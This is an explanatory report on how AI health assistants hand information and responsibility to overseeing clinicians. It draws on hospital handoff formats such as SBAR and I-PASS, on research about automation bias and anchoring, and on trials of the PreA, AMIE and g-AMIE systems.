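# Designing handoffs between AI assistants and the human professionals overseeing a user

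## What a handoff is and how oversight of an assistant can be arranged

AI assistants now do some of the work that falls between a person's meetings with a doctor, therapist, tutor or adviser. The assistant is the software that talks with the user or drafts what the user receives. The overseeing professional is the human who stays responsible for the user throughout. Designers have to decide how the two pass information and responsibility to each other. Hospitals worked on a version of this problem, between humans, long before chatbots arrived. Most of the evidence about assistants also comes from health care, with less from tutoring and very little from legal aid.

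For example, a patient who started a new blood pressure tablet last week tells her clinic's chatbot on Tuesday evening that she gets dizzy when she stands up. The chatbot asks some questions, suggests that she get up slowly, and reminds her that she sees her doctor on Friday. By Friday the doctor should know about the dizziness, what the chatbot advised, whether she kept taking the tablets, and which questions the chatbot never asked. Someone also has to be responsible for her before then, in case she faints on Wednesday. A chatbot holds no licence and answers to no medical board, so the responsibility falls to the doctor or the clinic, even if neither knows about the Tuesday conversation.

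### Information and responsibility

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which publishes teamwork training for hospitals and clinics, defines a handoff in *Tool: Handoff* as a standardized way of transferring information, "along with authority and responsibility", when a patient's care changes hands. With an assistant, a handoff passes information about a user, and responsibility for the next step, between the assistant and the professional. People who build software tend to think only about the information.

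According to AHRQ, the sender stays accountable until the receiver knows that responsibility has moved, and may not assume without confirmation that the receiver will read or understand a message. AHRQ considers acknowledgment particularly crucial when the handoff is electronic.

That rule works between two junior doctors at the end of a shift because the day doctor remains responsible for the patient until the night doctor confirms. It works badly when a chatbot files a note at nine in the evening and nobody opens it until Friday, because there is no outgoing doctor to remain responsible in the meantime. The system's designer has to decide in advance who is responsible for the patient until a human acknowledges the note, and what happens if no human does.

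An escalation is an immediate handoff, made because the assistant or a fixed rule indicates that the user needs a human now. Some triggers come from the patient's situation and others from the assistant's limits. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health AI agents that deal directly with patients, covers the first kind. It tests whether the agent recognizes red flags and urgent symptoms, and whether it identifies situations that call for professional judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general manual on software agents, lists triggers of the second kind, such as a task on which the agent has stopped making progress or one beyond its abilities. The dizzy patient could set off either kind. Chest pain along with the dizziness would be a red flag, and a request to halve the dose is a question the chatbot should not answer. Each added trigger also produces some false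 alarms, which are escalations for users who did not need a professional.

Information also has to travel from the professional to the assistant. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* warns against treating a handover as one-way communication, because the receiver must be able to ask questions. Handoffs with an assistant require more than this, since the professional knows things the assistant needs before it says anything to the user. A doctor has a target blood pressure in mind, does not want the assistant discussing doses, and remembers that the patient had a fall last year. A tutor knows which topic the pupil is stuck on and that the assistant should not give away answers. A therapist knows what came up in the last session and which exercise the client agreed to try.

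Information from the professional also goes out of date. To earn the top safety score in *PatientAgentBench*, an agent must, among other things, check old or outside record data with the patient and treat an empty field as possibly incomplete. If the allergy field is empty, for example, the agent should ask the patient whether she has any allergies rather than telling her she has none.

### Four arrangements

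Designers can put the professional at four different points.

| Arrangement | With the dizzy patient | Can the doctor stop bad advice before she sees it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary before a meeting | The chatbot interviews her on Tuesday, and the doctor reads a summary just before Friday's visit | No, so the chatbot had better stick to questions |
| Review before sending | The chatbot drafts a reply, and she sees nothing until the doctor approves it | Yes |
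| Review after sending | She gets the reply at once, and the doctor reads the exchange on Wednesday morning | No, but he can correct it |
| Live supervision | The doctor watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it | Yes, if he is quick |

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a research system in which the AI takes a patient's history but must not deliver a diagnosis or a management plan. The paper defines a diagnosis as a specific one fitted to the patient's symptoms, history or results, and a management recommendation as advice on treatment, drugs, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes tailored to the patient's needs. The second definition is broad enough that even "get up slowly" might count. A primary care doctor later opens the case on a review screen and either signs off on a message to the patient or chooses a follow-up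 consultation. This lets the patient talk to the AI at any hour and the doctor review the case at another time.

Review before sending makes users wait. A draft written on Tuesday evening may not be reviewed until Wednesday, which is fine for a question about diet but bad for a patient who is about to faint, so this arrangement still needs a way to escalate urgent cases. Review after sending removes the wait, but some users will read something wrong before it is corrected. That is tolerable where a correction the next morning undoes the damage. Live supervision takes a professional's full attention throughout each conversation, so it saves little or no labour. It makes most sense while a system is new and nobody knows how it fails. In some places the law limits the choice by requiring a professional's review.

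In any of the four arrangements, a reviewer needs the right information and the power to act on it. According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of AI agents, this means the relevant evidence, the proposed action and the unresolved uncertainty, together with authority to pause, reject or resume the work. The survey also notes that review can become so burdensome that it happens in name only. For example, a doctor who has an approve button but no transcript, and sixty messages waiting, can provide very little oversight.

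### What hospitals learned about handoffs between people

Hospitals have tried to improve handoffs mainly by standardizing what the sender must cover and in what order. SBAR and I-PASS are the two formats with the most research behind them.

SBAR stands for Situation, Background, Assessment, Recommendation. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* has a sample phone call from a nurse to a doctor that goes through all four:

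- Situation, a brief statement of the problem. The nurse gives her name and unit, and describes a 55-year-old man who is pale, sweaty, weak and confused and complains of chest pressure.
- Background, the facts that bear on it. He has a history of high blood pressure and came in with gastrointestinal bleeding. His blood pressure is now 90/50 and his pulse 120.
- Assessment, what the sender thinks is going on. She believes he is actively bleeding and cannot rule out a heart attack, and she names the blood tests that she does not have.
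- Recommendation, what the sender wants. She asks for an electrocardiogram and lab tests, and for the doctor to come right away.

In AHRQ's *Tool: SBAR*, the last step also includes repeating back the other person's response to make sure both people heard the same thing. AHRQ suggests that clinics could also teach a version to patients, which makes SBAR a plausible template for the information a chatbot collects from a patient.

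I-PASS is longer, and its last item belongs to the receiver. These are the items as AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* sets them out, with the dizzy patient filled in:

- Illness severity: stable, "watcher" or unstable. She is a watcher, someone who is all right for now but might get worse.
- Patient summary: a summary statement, the events that led here, the treatment plan and the current assessment. She started a new tablet last week and has been dizzy on standing since Sunday.
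- Action list: what remains to be done, by when, and who owns each item. A nurse phones her on Wednesday to get a blood pressure reading.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might happen, and what to do then. If she faints, she goes to the emergency department.
- Synthesis by receiver: the receiver sums up what he heard, asks questions and restates the key actions.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) made I-PASS well known. The study covered handoffs by residents, the junior doctors who look after inpatients day to day, on children's wards in nine hospitals. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first count. Nurses searched records and incident reports, and two physicians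 classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm that no one could have prevented barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100, as one would expect if the improvement came from the handoffs and not from the wards receiving healthier children. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

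This evidence is limited because it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no untreated hospitals as controls. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites, but the count rose at one of the others. Medication errors, the largest single category, did not change significantly. Besides the mnemonic, the residents got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer module, a poster campaign, and feedback from senior doctors who observed handoffs. Nobody can tell from the results which of these mattered.

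A larger follow-up also found improvements, though its measurements were weaker. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) introduced the program at 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general wards. The share of observed sessions in which spoken handoffs usually or always had all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and residents reported 47% fewer harms from bad handoffs. But the residents knew they had just been through a safety program when they made those reports. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, though they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team ran the analysis.

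*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), a review of the previous ten years of research, rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events as moderate in certainty, and the evidence for SBAR as low. Nearly all the I-PASS evidence comes from its developers. Two randomized trials of I-PASS found no statistically significant effect on patients' clinical outcomes, although outcomes such as length of stay are not sensitive measures of whether handoffs improved. Large improvements in how faithfully staff followed the SBAR format appeared only in classrooms, and the improvements on real wards were small to moderate. A German trial of an extended SBAR checklist, used on tablets in intensive care, found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions across 1,038 admissions.

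None of these studies had an AI giving or receiving the handoff, so some of their findings should carry over and some probably will not. In the 32-hospital project, it took 18 months of coaching to get tired people to mention all five elements, whereas software can fill in five fields every time. But software cannot complete the fifth element, synthesis by the receiver, on its own. A summary sent to an inbox involves no such synthesis unless someone builds in that step.

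The handoff package in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has the same gap, since nothing in it shows that the recipient has understood it. The sender provides all five parts: the original goal word for word, a summary of what the agent has done and what failed, the reason for escalating with the evidence, the saved state so that work can resume, and suggested next steps clearly labelled as suggestions. Two of these improve on the hospital formats. The user's own words let the professional notice when the summary has drifted from them, and the reason for escalating helps him decide where to look first.

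### Complacency, automation bias and anchoring

Suppose that the summary arrives, it is well organized, and it is usually right. This creates a different difficulty.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose the chatbot's summary attributes the dizziness to dehydration. A doctor who has read forty accurate summaries this week and approves this one without opening the transcript is complacent. A doctor who opens the transcript, sees that the dizziness began the day after the new tablet, and still accepts dehydration as the cause shows automation bias. So does a doctor who never asks about fainting because the chatbot did not flag it. The two often occur together, and an unflagged problem that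 nobody looked for could count as either.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated and decision-support systems, attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, as often happens in a clinic. Experts are susceptible as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The review predates today's chatbots, so only newer experiments can show how strongly its findings apply to a doctor reading fluent prose. Still, it gives little reason to expect that assigning a senior reviewer and reminding them to be careful will be enough to prevent either problem.

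Reliability makes this worse, as a hypothetical example shows. A doctor approves 50 messages a day, and one in 200 contains a serious error, so he sees a bad message about every four working days. The rest of his checks find nothing and delay his other work. If the assistant improves until only one message in 1,000 is bad, he sees one about every twenty working days and checks less carefully. If he used to catch 80% of errors and now catches 40%, the errors reaching patients fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 messages. Patients are better off, but a clinic that still assumed he caught 80% would expect only 2 errors to reach them, a third of the actual number.

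Anchoring, a separate problem, means judging too close to the first answer one has seen, and it can affect even a doctor who checks everything. If "dehydration" is the first thing he reads on Friday, his own estimate may stay near it even after he reads the record carefully. The hospital formats don't prevent this, because SBAR includes the sender's assessment and recommendation, and handoffs under the agent manual include suggested next steps. A good opinion saves the receiver time, but a bad one reaches him before he has formed his own. That undercuts one benefit AHRQ sees in a handoff, the chance for "a new pair of eyes" to evaluate the situation.

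## Chatbot interviews before a doctor's visit, in China and in Boston

Of the four arrangements, a summary before a meeting is the easiest to add to an ordinary clinic, because the doctor is about to see the patient anyway and can check whatever looks wrong. Researchers have tried it with real patients at two hospitals in western China and at a clinic in Boston. The Chinese trial was about twenty times larger and, unlike the Boston study, had a control group. In Boston, more than a quarter of the clinicians who answered a question about the chatbot's material said they hadn't had a chance to read it before the appointment.

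### PreA's report to the specialist

Patients in China often go straight to a hospital specialist, without a family doctor first taking a history or writing a referral letter. The specialist then has a few minutes with a patient they have never met. PreA, short for "preassessment", is a chatbot that takes the history and writes the referral in the family doctor's place. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe building it on a small OpenAI model and revising it with help from patients, caregivers, nurses, community health workers and doctors from 11 provinces.

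The patient talks or types on a phone. The developers aimed for eight to ten exchanges, and patients in the trial averaged nine, which took about three and a half minutes. PreA then generates one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, which the developers hoped would make anchoring less likely. The specialist gets a report with the patient's details, main complaint, symptoms, medical and family history, suggested tests, preliminary diagnoses, treatment recommendations and a brief summary. For the dizzy patient, the report might list a side effect of the new tablet first and dehydration second, and suggest measuring her blood pressure lying down and then standing.

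The report contains all four parts of SBAR. It omits the severity grade and contingency plan of I-PASS, but they matter less here because the specialist meets the patient moments after reading the report, and nobody has to look after her in between.

Specialists read the report on the patient's own phone. The researchers chose the phone so that doctors could not copy the text into their clinical notes, a crude but probably effective precaution. It also gave doctors the report when they needed it. They spent an average of 15 seconds on it, which is enough time to read the complaint and the names of the suggested diagnoses, but hardly enough to weigh the arguments against those diagnoses.

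The trial ran from February to April 2025 in 24 specialties at two teaching hospitals, one in Guilin and one in Gansu province, with 111 specialists taking part. Staff approached patients in the waiting rooms, and a computer assigned each one at random to one of three groups. The researchers analysed 2,069 people, some of them relatives or carers answering for a patient:

- 691 used PreA on their own.
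- 689 used it with a medical assistant on hand to help.
- 689 did not use it. Their specialists received a "report" containing only age and sex.

Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes with it, a reduction of 29%. They averaged 3.17 minutes in the group with a medical assistant, so the assistant made no measurable difference. On a scale from one to five, specialists rated the report's help in coordinating care at an average of 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without. Patients rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without. Their ratings of the doctor's attentiveness and of the visit as a whole were also about half a point higher with PreA.

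### What the ratings and the shorter visits prove

The doctors' ratings are the weakest evidence. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, points out that specialists did not know whether a patient had had an assistant's help, but could easily tell a full referral report from a line giving age and sex. Almost any organized page of information would rate higher than that line. So the two-point difference shows that specialists prefer PreA's report to almost no information, which is worth knowing because a bad enough report would be a nuisance. It cannot show that PreA does better than a paper form that patients fill in while they wait, a comparison that would have been cheap to run and more interesting.

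Patients also knew which group they were in. Trying a new tool and getting attention from researchers may well make patients feel better about the whole visit. That alone might raise ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale, though some of the gain could still be real.

Consultation length is much better evidence because the researchers took it from hospital and system records. However, it excludes the time doctors spent reading the report before they began talking to the patient. With reading time included, doctors spent 3.39 minutes per patient with PreA and 4.48 without, a saving of about 24% rather than 29%. Basu adds that the patient's time with the chatbot isn't counted either, so part of the saving is work shifted onto the patient. That seems a minor drawback in these hospitals, where patients waited about 34 minutes on average and most would presumably rather spend three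 of them describing their symptoms than doing nothing.

Specialists who took part in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar specialists outside it. But the participating doctors volunteered rather than being assigned at random, so they may already have been quicker.

A shorter visit can be better or worse. If a doctor skips the question about other medicines because the report already lists them, and the list is right, he saves twenty seconds without harming anyone. He also saves time if he stops asking questions because the report suggested dehydration and that sounds plausible, and the trial's data don't distinguish between the two visits. Basu notes that the researchers did not check diagnoses against an independent standard or count repeat visits, time to a correct diagnosis or adverse events. The trial therefore shows that PreA speeds up very short consultations,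 but not whether patients got better or worse care.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's conclusions. They took 876 clinical notes, about two thirds of them from visits with PreA, and trained a program to distinguish those from the notes for visits without it. The program did no better than chance. The researchers also compared the notes part by part, from history to treatment plan, and found no significant differences. They considered these results compelling evidence that specialists had not simply adopted the AI's output.

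That is too strong, because the part-by-part comparison counted the diagnoses, tests and treatments in each note without checking which ones they were. A doctor who wrote "dehydration" where he would otherwise have written "side effect of new tablet" would still be counted as giving one diagnosis. The program that analyzed the full text might have detected a widespread shift in wording, but not wrong decisions about a handful of patients. Basu argues more generally that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than observing when doctors accept, change or reject a suggestion.

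The doctors' own answers don't fit very well with the idea that PreA had no effect on their decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called it useful or very useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named the diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, while fewer named the history-taking. The suggestions may mostly have confirmed what the doctors already thought, or they may have changed some decisions in ways that a count of diagnoses would miss.

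A later comparison has the same problem. PreA's report agreed with the specialist's note on the diagnosis in 67% of visits. Disagreement was rare, between 3% and 6% depending on the part of the note, and in the remaining visits the specialist had written nothing to compare. Agreement would be high if PreA were accurate, but also if specialists went along with whatever it suggested. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having PreA interview the control patients as well and keeping those reports from the doctors. If doctors agreed just as often with reports they had never read, anchoring could not explain the agreement.

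Basu also mentions a commercial interest. Tencent's WeChat AI team gave technical support, and PreA's owners are discussing licences and plan to develop it as a regulated medical device.

### A summary with or without a diagnosis

Another Chinese trial addresses the anchoring question more directly. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) is a registered plan to randomly assign about 150 specialist clinic visits to three groups of about 50. In two groups, patients answer the same questions on a tablet before they see the doctor. One group's doctors then get a structured summary of the complaint, the history and earlier tests. The other group's doctors get that summary plus a proposed diagnosis and plan, written up as a complete draft note for the medical record, which they can use, edit or discard. The third group has ordinary visits. The researchers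 planned to measure consultation time, how often the final diagnosis matched an expert's, and how much of the draft doctors kept.

This tests anchoring because doctors in the two AI groups get the same facts, but only one group also gets an opinion. Both groups would read that the dizziness began the day after the new tablet, and one would also read "probable dehydration". If that group settled on dehydration more often, the facts could not explain the difference.

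One weakness of the comparison is that the draft note also saves typing. A tired doctor might keep a diagnosis he only half believes because changing it means rewriting the plan underneath. The result is the same for the patient, but the remedy would differ, since a clinic could keep providing the diagnosis without the ready-made note.

The averages could also mislead. If doctors rely on the AI's opinion, a tool that is right most of the time could raise their overall accuracy while making them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. To detect this, the researchers would have to separately analyze the visits where the AI erred. For a fair comparison, they would also need to know what the AI would have proposed for patients in the summary-only group, which the registration does not mention recording.

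With 50 visits per group, there may not be enough of these cases anyway. If doctors are right about 80% of the time, differences of up to about 16 percentage points between two such groups could easily be due to chance. And if the AI is wrong in one visit in five, harm from anchoring can appear in only ten visits in each group.

The researchers expected to finish the trial on 3 April 2026. The registry entry, dated January 2026, contains no results, and no paper seems to have appeared by early December. People designing referral reports can't yet look up whether leaving out the diagnosis makes specialists more accurate.

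### What patients carry into the room

Leaving the diagnosis out of the doctor's summary has a limited effect if the chatbot has already told the patient. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that served only patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan. Across 12,498 online appointments in June and early July 2025, they sent a link to the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the patients, usually about a day before the visit. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link.

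When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 95% of the time, compared with 8% for antibiotics. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers building chatbots to avoid legal liability, since a drug that harms someone can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary blood test rarely does. They sent the same patients' opening messages to six other widely used models and found that all of them favored tests in the same way, though some were much less cautious about drugs than others.

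Patients' care changed in the same direction. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Most patients never opened the link, so the estimated effect on those who did is far larger, a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. In their study of PreA, Tao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of treatments recorded in the notes, so PreA probably did not change prescribing nearly as much.

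It is hard to say whether any of this was good for patients. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, and the patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks. But some of the prescriptions they didn't get may have been needed. Patients offered the chatbot were also less inclined to follow the doctor's advice and less satisfied with the visit, whereas PreA's patients were more satisfied. Only 13% of patients answered that survey, and fewer of those with the chatbot did, so the contrast may not mean much.

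In a handoff, the doctor needs to know what the assistant told the patient as well as what the patient told the assistant. Without a record of the assistant's advice, the doctor has to guess why a patient is asking for a blood test. The patient might be worried, have a family history, or be repeating what a chatbot said.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a Google experiment with chatbots that prepare patients for a visit, offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Two chatbots with a structured preparation procedure left more patients feeling ready for the visit and confident about what to ask than a chatbot with minimal instructions did. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated all three chatbots similarly high on medical safety. Patients answered the survey straight after the chat, so the study did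 not measure what happened once they met a doctor.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's conversational system for diagnosis. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025, and report the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. In this study, AMIE could name possible diagnoses to patients, with disclaimers and as topics to raise at the appointment. It also suggested next steps if the patient asked. Another version, g-AMIE, instead leaves any diagnosis to a doctor who signs off.

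One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. Before offering any diagnoses, AMIE summarized its understanding and invited corrections, so the patient could catch a misunderstanding before it reached anyone else. The treating clinician was to receive the full transcript and an automatic summary, which included the possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but the researchers withheld it from the clinician and kept it for their own comparison. The Boston handoff therefore falls between those of the two AI groups in the registered Chinese trial. It also addresses the problem seen in Sichuan, because a clinician who reads the transcript can see what the patient has heard.

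A doctor watched every conversation live. Each patient shared her screen on a video call with one of seven specialists in internal medicine, whose camera and microphone were off during the chat. The supervisor had instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

- there was immediate concern that the patient might harm herself or someone else
- the chat was causing her significant emotional distress
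- the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to end the session

Afterwards the supervisor rejoined the call to answer questions and correct any mistakes. The supervisor was never the clinician who would see the patient at the visit, so each patient dealt with two professionals as well as the chatbot.

Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Two patients who should have been excluded still reached the chat, one who was pregnant and one with a mental health problem. Both wanted to talk about something other than the reason on their booking. An assistant that relies on the booking to decide which patients are safe to interview will make the same mistake.

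### Zero stops and the rule of three

None of the supervisors stopped any of the 100 conversations. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the aim of the Boston study as demonstrating safety through measures such as the number of interruptions by the supervisor. Zero is the best possible result, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a low rate of interruptions.

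Suppose that some fixed share *p* of conversations would need a stop. The chance that any one conversation doesn't need one is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 100 in a row don't is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That gives the following:

| True share of conversations that need a stop | Chance of seeing no stops in 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

If one conversation in a hundred needed to be stopped, a study of 100 conversations like this one would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the true rate, *p*, where the chance of seeing no events falls to 5%. For *n* conversations, that means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p* for small *p*, the limit is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and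 it means the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* trials with no events. For 100 conversations, that is 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%.

The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If patients had talked to AMIE before each visit, a 3% rate would have meant that about 44 conversations needed to be stopped. To bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000, the researchers would have to watch 3,000 conversations without a stop.

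Even the 3% limit is optimistic. After 50 conversations, the researchers moved AMIE to a smaller, faster version of its underlying model because the first had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the newer version alone has only 50 conversations on record, which raises its limit to 6%. The calculation also assumes that supervisors notice every conversation that ought to stop. If they noticed only half, the limit would double. It also covers only patients like those in the study, who knew that a doctor was watching and may have behaved differently as a result. No patient in the study had to go to emergency care, so how AMIE handles a real emergency remains untested.

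Supervisors stopped no chats, but they also had less reason to stop one because they could correct problems at the end. They made medical remarks to three patients. In one case, the supervisor asked more about the symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected the date of a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future.

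Two of those three concern what to do if things are worse than they look, which the contingency item in I-PASS is meant to cover. As far as the study shows, none of the three patients came to harm, but without a supervisor they might have waited up to five days for somebody to ask or explain. Three in 100 is also a small number, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. This rate seems more useful than the number of stops to a clinic deciding whether it can do without live supervision, because it reflects how often a doctor thought something needed adding.

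### Handoffs that nobody had a chance to read

Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments, and clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the remaining 98 visits. In 16 of those 60 surveys (27%), the clinician said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit.

Nobody knows whether clinicians read the material for the other 38 visits. The unread share of all visits could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if all of those clinicians read it, to 55%, if none did. Clinicians who never saw the material may have been less likely to fill in a survey about it, in which case 27% is too low.

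Transcripts were delayed because AMIE ran outside the clinic's electronic record system, so staff had to move each one into secure storage and then email it to the clinician. Sometimes the transcript did not arrive before the visit. Some clinicians who did get it in time complained that it arrived outside the period they set aside for preparation, so they had to go over the same patient twice. When a resident was due to see the patient, only the resident got the email, because the researchers could not predict which senior doctor would be supervising that day. The senior doctor, who had the final say on the plan, therefore depended on the resident to pass on what the chatbot had found.

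Brodeur and colleagues expect a connection to the record system to solve much of this, and it should solve the lateness. But it won't show whether the clinician has opened the file. AHRQ's rule is that a sender should wait for confirmation. The Boston set-up had no such step, so the researchers learned which handoffs had failed only from a survey after the visit. A failed handoff usually does little harm, because the patient can explain everything again. But a patient who has already typed out her symptoms may assume that the doctor has read them and say less. PreA's method looks better here because the patient shows the doctor the report on her phone at the start of the consultation. He is unlikely to miss it, even if he gives it only 15 seconds.

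The clinicians who did get to read the material mostly liked it. These are the 44 surveys that remain after leaving out the 16:

| Question | Yes, or probably | Neutral or no answer | No, or probably not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was preparing with AMIE's material helpful? | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Was it harmless? | 30 | 13 | 1 |
| Did it change what you did at the visit? | 25 | 11 | 8 |
| Do you trust the information? | 28 | 15 | 1 |

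The headline figure, that 75% found it helpful, applies only to those 44. Of all 98 visits, 33, or about a third, have a report of a helpful handoff. In interviews, ten of the clinicians said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, which is praise but also suggests checking the summaries as closely as a student's work.

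More than half said that the material had changed what they did. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the changes were improvements, but the handoff did have influence, so the quality of AMIE's list of diagnoses matters. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed each patient's records to settle on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases. It was among the first three entries in 73 cases and at the top in 55. A clinician who anchors on the first entry would therefore start with the wrong diagnosis in 43 of the 98 cases, even though the full list usually contains the right one.

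These scores may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on the judgment of clinicians, many of whom had read AMIE's list before the visit. The reviewers did not see the list, but it could have influenced the records they worked from. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because the illnesses were easier to diagnose or because the clinicians anchored on AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases, so the list's influence on the records can't explain most of that accuracy.

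The study gives little reason to think that sending AMIE's confidence along with its list would protect the clinician. AMIE grew more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not it was heading for the right answer, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues kept its written reasoning from the clinicians, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit, and they doubt that it would have improved anyone's diagnosis. Some of the supervisors, who had watched the conversations from start to finish, warned about anchoring and about clinicians relying on AMIE too much.

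Google paid for the study and employs many of its authors. It has since started a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, a US virtual care provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that second study as still under way.

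## Doctors signing off on a diagnosis and plan proposed by AI

g-AMIE (short for "guardrailed AMIE") has no live supervisor, unlike AMIE in the Boston clinic, so a doctor must approve its diagnosis, plan and draft message before the patient sees them. Google tested this review process in a simulation with actors playing patients. The drafts were good, and checking them took doctors less time than a consultation would have. But the doctors' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

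### From the interview to the review screen

g-AMIE consists of three agents built on the same Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. One talks to the patient, one screens what the first is about to say, and one writes up the case. The interview has three phases:

1. General history. The agent asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family, and updates a running summary before each reply. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on turns.
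2. Testing the list. It asks questions that help to separate the candidates. It might ask the dizzy patient whether she feels dizzy only on standing, and whether she has been drinking less than usual.
3. Closing. It gives her its summary, invites corrections and questions, and tells her that a doctor will receive the transcript.

Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful tends to answer. So the screening agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice, with up to three attempts per turn. To test how well the underlying model spots such advice, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 older conversations. The students agreed with one another 80% of the time. The model matched the combined labels of the two students who agreed most with each other about 96% of the time, which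 is high, although dropping the third student probably made the test easier.

The last agent writes a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records. SOAP stands for its four parts:

- Subjective: what the patient reports. She started a new tablet last week and gets dizzy when she stands up.
- Objective: what someone has measured or observed, such as a blood pressure reading from her monitor at home.
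- Assessment: the likely diagnosis and the alternatives, with reasons. A side effect of the tablet comes first and dehydration second.
- Plan: tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. She needs a blood pressure check lying and standing, and perhaps a lower dose.

The agent writes the subjective and objective sections of the SOAP note from the transcript, uses them to write the assessment and plan, and then turns the whole note into a plain-language message. Unlike I-PASS, SOAP has no severity grade or contingency plan, and the lack of a contingency plan turned out to matter.

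The doctor's review screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then either send the message or ask the patient for a follow-up consultation.

Ten physicians helped design this screen. In hour-long video interviews, the researchers asked them to think of the AI as a resident checking in by text, and to sketch the screen they would want. All ten wanted SOAP notes, which they already knew how to read quickly, and the transcript, so they could see how the AI had reached its conclusions and which symptoms the patient had reported or denied. They also wanted to edit every part of the note. These are sensible requests from people who want control, but they do little to prevent complacency, or to prevent anchoring, since the AI's diagnosis is on the screen from the start.

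### Sixty cases, played three times

Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios, each with an answer key. They played every scenario three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under some supervision by a doctor. g-AMIE and the clinicians all had to withhold individual advice, write a SOAP note and draft a message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases on the screen and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. They did not know which cases came from the AI. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

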